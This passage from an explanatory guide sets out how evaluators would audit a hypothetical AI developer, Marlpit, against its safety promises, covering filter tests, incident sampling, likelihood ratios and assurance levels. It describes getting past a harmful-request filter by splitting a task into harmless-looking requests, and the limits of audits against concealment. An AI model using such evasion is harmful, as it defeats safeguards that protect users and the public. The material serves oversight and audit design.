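The reviewers can draw on four classes of information. For the filter, these would include:

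| Class | What it covers | Example | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | How the company intends to govern itself | A chart naming the filter's owner | The owner may never check it |
| Procedural | How it puts its policies into practice | Written steps for changing the filter | Engineers may skip the steps |
| Operational | What staff do from day to day | Messages between on-call engineers | Nobody may have noticed a failure |
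| Technical | The models and the systems around them | System logs and live tests | The tests may miss a short gap |

A reviewer with only the first two classes could confirm that Marlpit planned to run a filter, but not that the filter worked. Technical information is the most revealing and the most sensitive. Marlpit's plan uses all four classes because the filter promise is about what happens on live systems.

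### Translating a promise into controls

Reviewers could grade Marlpit on the framework's own wording, which takes little effort but leaves a lot to the reviewers' opinion. They could also grade how well developed each of its processes is, on a scale from "reactive" to "optimized". Homewood and colleagues think this probably goes beyond a compliance review, because the company would have to define several levels, only one of which counts as compliance. Or reviewers could translate each promise into controls, which are specific steps that they can mark yes or no.

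For the incident promise, the controls might be:

1. An engineer logs each incident within one day of discovery.
2. A named manager decides within three days whether it is serious.
3. The manager sends a notice to the affected customers by day 15.
4. Someone searches customer complaints every month for incidents that nobody logged.

The reviewers then test a random selection of the controls to help explain any late notices. They base the verdict on the notices themselves, because Marlpit could appoint the manager and hold the monthly search but still send notices late, or do neither and send every notice on time. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly proposes building an assessment around a developer's safety claims and trying to verify or falsify them.

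### The evidence for each promise

| Promise | Documents | Inspection | People to ask | Sample | Not delivered if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named tests | Release notes and dated results | Rerun one test per major release | Test lead and release manager | All releases, then every named test on the major ones | Fewer than three quarters of the tests finished before release |
| Filter | Change logs and settings | Send 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests | On-call engineers | All four routes, one random day a week | Any route lacked an active filter for more than 24 hours in total |
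| Incident reports | Incident log, messages and notices | Trace each incident back to its first sign | Customers and cloud providers | 60 random incidents and 200 random business customers | Seven or more of the 60 reports were late |
| Pause | Every result from the cyberattack test | Rerun the test with refusals switched off | The person who can order a pause | All major releases | A model reached 60% and stayed on sale for more than 24 hours |
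| Staff protection | Policy and personnel files | Submit a trial report | All staff by survey, and everyone who raised a concern by interview | Everyone in both groups | The channel doesn't work, or there is one confirmed case of retaliation |

A result between full delivery and the last column counts as partly delivered.

For the named tests, the evaluators read the notes for every release, because Marlpit could avoid testing by calling a major release minor. Rerunning some of the tests shows whether the recorded scores are believable. The evaluation firm also compares the tested model's answers with the public product's, to check that Marlpit released the version it tested.

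The standard for the filter is strict because an attacker needs only one unprotected route. Testing on one random day a week would catch a two-day gap less than a third of the time, so the evaluators also read the change logs. They run the tests through ordinary customer accounts and hold back some of the harmful requests until the last quarter, in case Marlpit adjusts the filter to block the ones it has already seen.

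The evaluators ask customers when they received their incident notices instead of relying only on Marlpit's sent folder. If an incident also meets California's definition, Marlpit has to report it to the state. But those reports are exempt from public records requests, as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains, so the evaluators would have to get a copy from Marlpit.

For the pause promise, the evaluators ask for every run of the cyberattack test, because a company that ran it five times could report only the lowest score. A score of 55% on a test with 100 tasks also has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the model's long-run success rate on similar tasks could be above the threshold. Marlpit and the evaluators agree in January that the highest valid score counts, with no allowance for error.

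The law gives staff only modest protection. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the penalty for violating California's whistleblower protections is $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. The evaluators therefore shouldn't assume the law has prevented retaliation. They don't know who used the anonymous channel, so they send interview invitations through it.

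### The results

| Entry | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Named tests before each major release | 11 of 12 tests finished before release, and one finished two days after | Partly delivered |
| 2. Filter active on every route | One cloud route had no filter for eight days | Not delivered |
| 3a. Logged incidents reported within 15 days | None of the 60 sampled reports was late | Delivered |
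| 3b. Incidents that staff knew about but did not log | Four incidents were missing from the log, but it is unclear whether staff knew of them | Cannot be verified |
| 4. Pause at 60% | The highest score was 44% | Not triggered |
| 5a. Working anonymous channel | The trial report received a reply and monthly updates | Delivered |
| 5b. No retaliation | 9 of the 24 people who raised concerns agreed to talk, and none reported retaliation | Cannot be verified |

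Excluding the untriggered promise leaves six, of which Marlpit delivered two, or 33%. If it also kept the two promises that the evaluators could not verify, the rate is 67%.

On 23 April, Marlpit moved one cloud provider's customers to a new server and forgot to send their requests through the filter. The model had not changed. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of problem configuration drift. The evaluators found the gap in their weekly test on 28 April and told Marlpit the same day, because keeping quiet would have left customers exposed. Marlpit fixed it on 30 April. Without the weekly test, the gap would probably have lasted longer than eight days, so its length makes Marlpit's own monitoring look better than it was.

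As with the 60 living trees, even if none of 60 randomly drawn reports is late, about 5% of all the reports could still be late. That would be nearly 30 of Marlpit's 600 reports. The evaluators should print this figure next to the verdict.

The draw also misses incidents that were never logged. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state, according to a summary reproduced by the law firm Sidley. But the state will publish only anonymised totals, so the evaluators could not tell which reports concerned Marlpit. Instead, they asked the cloud providers and 200 randomly chosen business customers, and heard of 20 serious incidents.

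Marlpit's log contained 16 of the 20. If it also contained 80% of all serious incidents, the true total would be 600 ÷ 0.8 = 750, with about 150 missing. Twenty incidents are too few for a precise estimate, and the number missing could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 470. This method also assumes that an incident customers noticed was no more likely than others to be in the log. Customers are probably more likely to notice large incidents, and Marlpit is probably more likely to log them, so 150 may be too low.

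Even so, the missing incidents don't prove that Marlpit broke its promise, because the 15 days start only when an employee discovers an incident. In all four cases, the customer says it phoned its account manager, but Marlpit has no record of the call. The entry is therefore "cannot be verified". Marlpit could prevent the same dispute next year by logging customer calls.

### Combining two pieces of evidence

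Marlpit had lost the original results file for one of the 11 tests that finished on time, the deception test on its second release. The evaluators confirmed the timing from two other sources. The test lead said in an interview that she saw the test finish on the Friday before release, and the cloud provider's billing records showed a job of the right size that week.

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of such evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the test finished on time, divided by the probability of seeing it if the test didn't. The evaluators give the interview a ratio of only 3, because the test lead might have misremembered or wanted to protect her team. They give the billing records a higher ratio of 10 because another company produced them, though the billed job could have been a different test.

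If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the evaluators can multiply:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × first ratio × second ratio

Even odds become 1 × 3 × 10 = 30 to 1, so the probability that the test finished on time is 30 ÷ 31, or about 97%. The interview alone would have given 75%, and the billing records alone 91%.

Now suppose that both pieces of evidence had come from the same company dashboard, one directly and one through a monthly report copied from it. If the dashboard was wrong, the report would be wrong too. After giving the stronger piece a ratio of 10, the evaluators should therefore give the other a ratio close to 1, which leaves the probability at about 91%.

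For example, throughout the eight-day filter failure, Marlpit's dashboard listed the filter as active on all four routes, because it checked only whether the filter was running, not whether requests were passing through it. The April report to the board repeated the claim. An evaluator who counted the dashboard and the board report as two sources would have been very confident in a false claim.

The ratios are judgements, so the evaluators should publish them and check how changing them affects the result. Halving both ratios would give odds of 7.5 to 1, or a probability of 88%. Starting from odds of 1 to 4 instead of even odds would also give 88%. If the evaluators required 95% to count a test as on time, either change would reduce the total from 11 to 10 of 12, but the verdict would still be "partly delivered".

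The same method helps with refusals. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without adequate justification. Suppose a company is equally likely to have kept or broken its promise, and that companies that broke a promise refuse twice as often as companies that kept it. A refusal then lowers the probability that the company kept its promise from 50% to 33%. This should count against the company, but it does not justify a finding of "not delivered" on its own.

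### What to publish and what happens next

Homewood and colleagues write that a company can keep the review secret, announce only that it took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report with its planned repairs. It can also give different readers different amounts of detail. The nuclear industry's peer reviews, for example, are confidential, but a power plant can say it has had one.

Marlpit's evaluators publish a summary with the full results table and give the detailed report to the board and the state. They write the summary themselves because a company writing its own could leave out the worst findings. Marlpit can correct factual errors in the draft, and the evaluators record any objection they reject.

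The company also has to decide in advance what consequences a failure will have. If failures never delay anything, it has little reason to fix them. But if it has to fix every failure before the next release, one late notice could hold up a launch, and staff may rush through superficial repairs. Homewood and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

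In January, Marlpit chose the named tests and the filter as its key areas. It agreed that after a failure in either, it would not make another major release until the evaluators had confirmed the repair. To confirm a filter repair, they needed four clean weekly tests in a row on the route that failed. After other failures, Marlpit publishes a repair date but can keep releasing models.

### How much confidence the results deserve

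Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to describe how much confidence an audit justifies:

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks, with access to several model versions and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in the documents | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
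| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with samples of logs, internal documents and interviews across several teams | Sloppy practice and selective reporting in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, hidden models and sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
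| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several separate teams, unannounced inspections and checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

An audit's level describes only how thoroughly the auditors looked, so an audit can establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI. They proposed AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and said the two highest levels were not yet feasible. Several of them work for organisations that assess or insure AI and could benefit if companies bought more audits, which is a reason for some caution about how much auditing they recommend. It doesn't weaken their account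 of what each level can miss.

The Marlpit review uses roughly the methods of an AAL-2 audit. Over a year, the evaluators rerun the company's tests, sample its records and interview staff. But an AAL-2 audit would also look at the company's wider practices, so the evaluators should claim moderate assurance only for the entries they checked, not for Marlpit as a whole.

Brundage and colleagues assign one level to an entire audit. A level for each entry is more informative here, because the evidence varies so much:

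| Entry | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3a and 5a | AAL-2 | The evaluators tested the systems or checked Marlpit's records against outside sources |
| 4 | AAL-1 | Marlpit supplied the version without refusals, and the evaluators could not confirm that it otherwise matched the public model |
| 3b and 5b | None | There is no conclusion to be confident in |

### Costs and security risks

The plan takes about 500 working days, or about $1 million at $2,000 a day. This is in line with the AAL-2 estimate, which Brundage and colleagues call highly uncertain.

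| Work | Days |
|---|---|
| Release tests and reruns, including the pause threshold | 160 |
| Weekly filter tests and change logs | 110 |
| Planning, management and reports | 100 |
| Incident sample and customer enquiries | 70 |
| Staff survey and interviews | 60 |

If money ran short, the filter tests and the incident work would be the best parts to keep. Together they take 180 days, and neither needs much specialised equipment. Marlpit also has to pay for its own employees' time, especially its lawyers' and engineers'. Homewood and colleagues recommend appointing one person to handle the reviewers' requests and carrying out an internal review first. An internal review in November would be too late to prevent the April filter problem, though one in March might have done so.

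Outside reviewers can cause a security breach. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Marlpit's evaluators would hold customer data from the incident files, the names of some employees who had raised concerns, and a list of harmful requests that got past the filter.

The plan therefore keeps the interview notes from the evaluators who test the filter, and the harmful requests from those who interview staff. Evaluators read the most sensitive files on company devices that record which files they open. This protects Marlpit, but it also lets the company see what interests the evaluators. Interview notes should therefore stay on the evaluators' own encrypted devices, where managers can't look up who said what.

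### What the plan would miss

Marlpit's five promises cover only the models it sells. If its engineers use a more capable model internally, the promises don't require Marlpit to test or filter it, and the evaluators might never learn that it exists. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a company by its most visible or best-behaved system. They also point out that someone who stole a model could run it without the filter, and none of the promises covers theft.

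The plan could also miss deliberate deception. If managers kept embarrassing incidents out of the log, the evaluators would learn only about the ones customers had noticed. The 15 people who declined an interview may include those Marlpit treated worst.

The filter tests use single requests, so they don't cover an attacker who splits a harmful task into several harmless-looking requests and combines the answers. New ways to get around the filter will also appear during the year. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, warns that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The evaluators could add new requests every quarter while keeping the original 50 to compare results over time.

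Finally, because this is a compliance review, a model that completed 59% of the cyberattack tasks could stay on sale all year without breaking the promise to pause. The evaluators can say in their report that they think the threshold is too high, but they should keep that opinion out of the results table.
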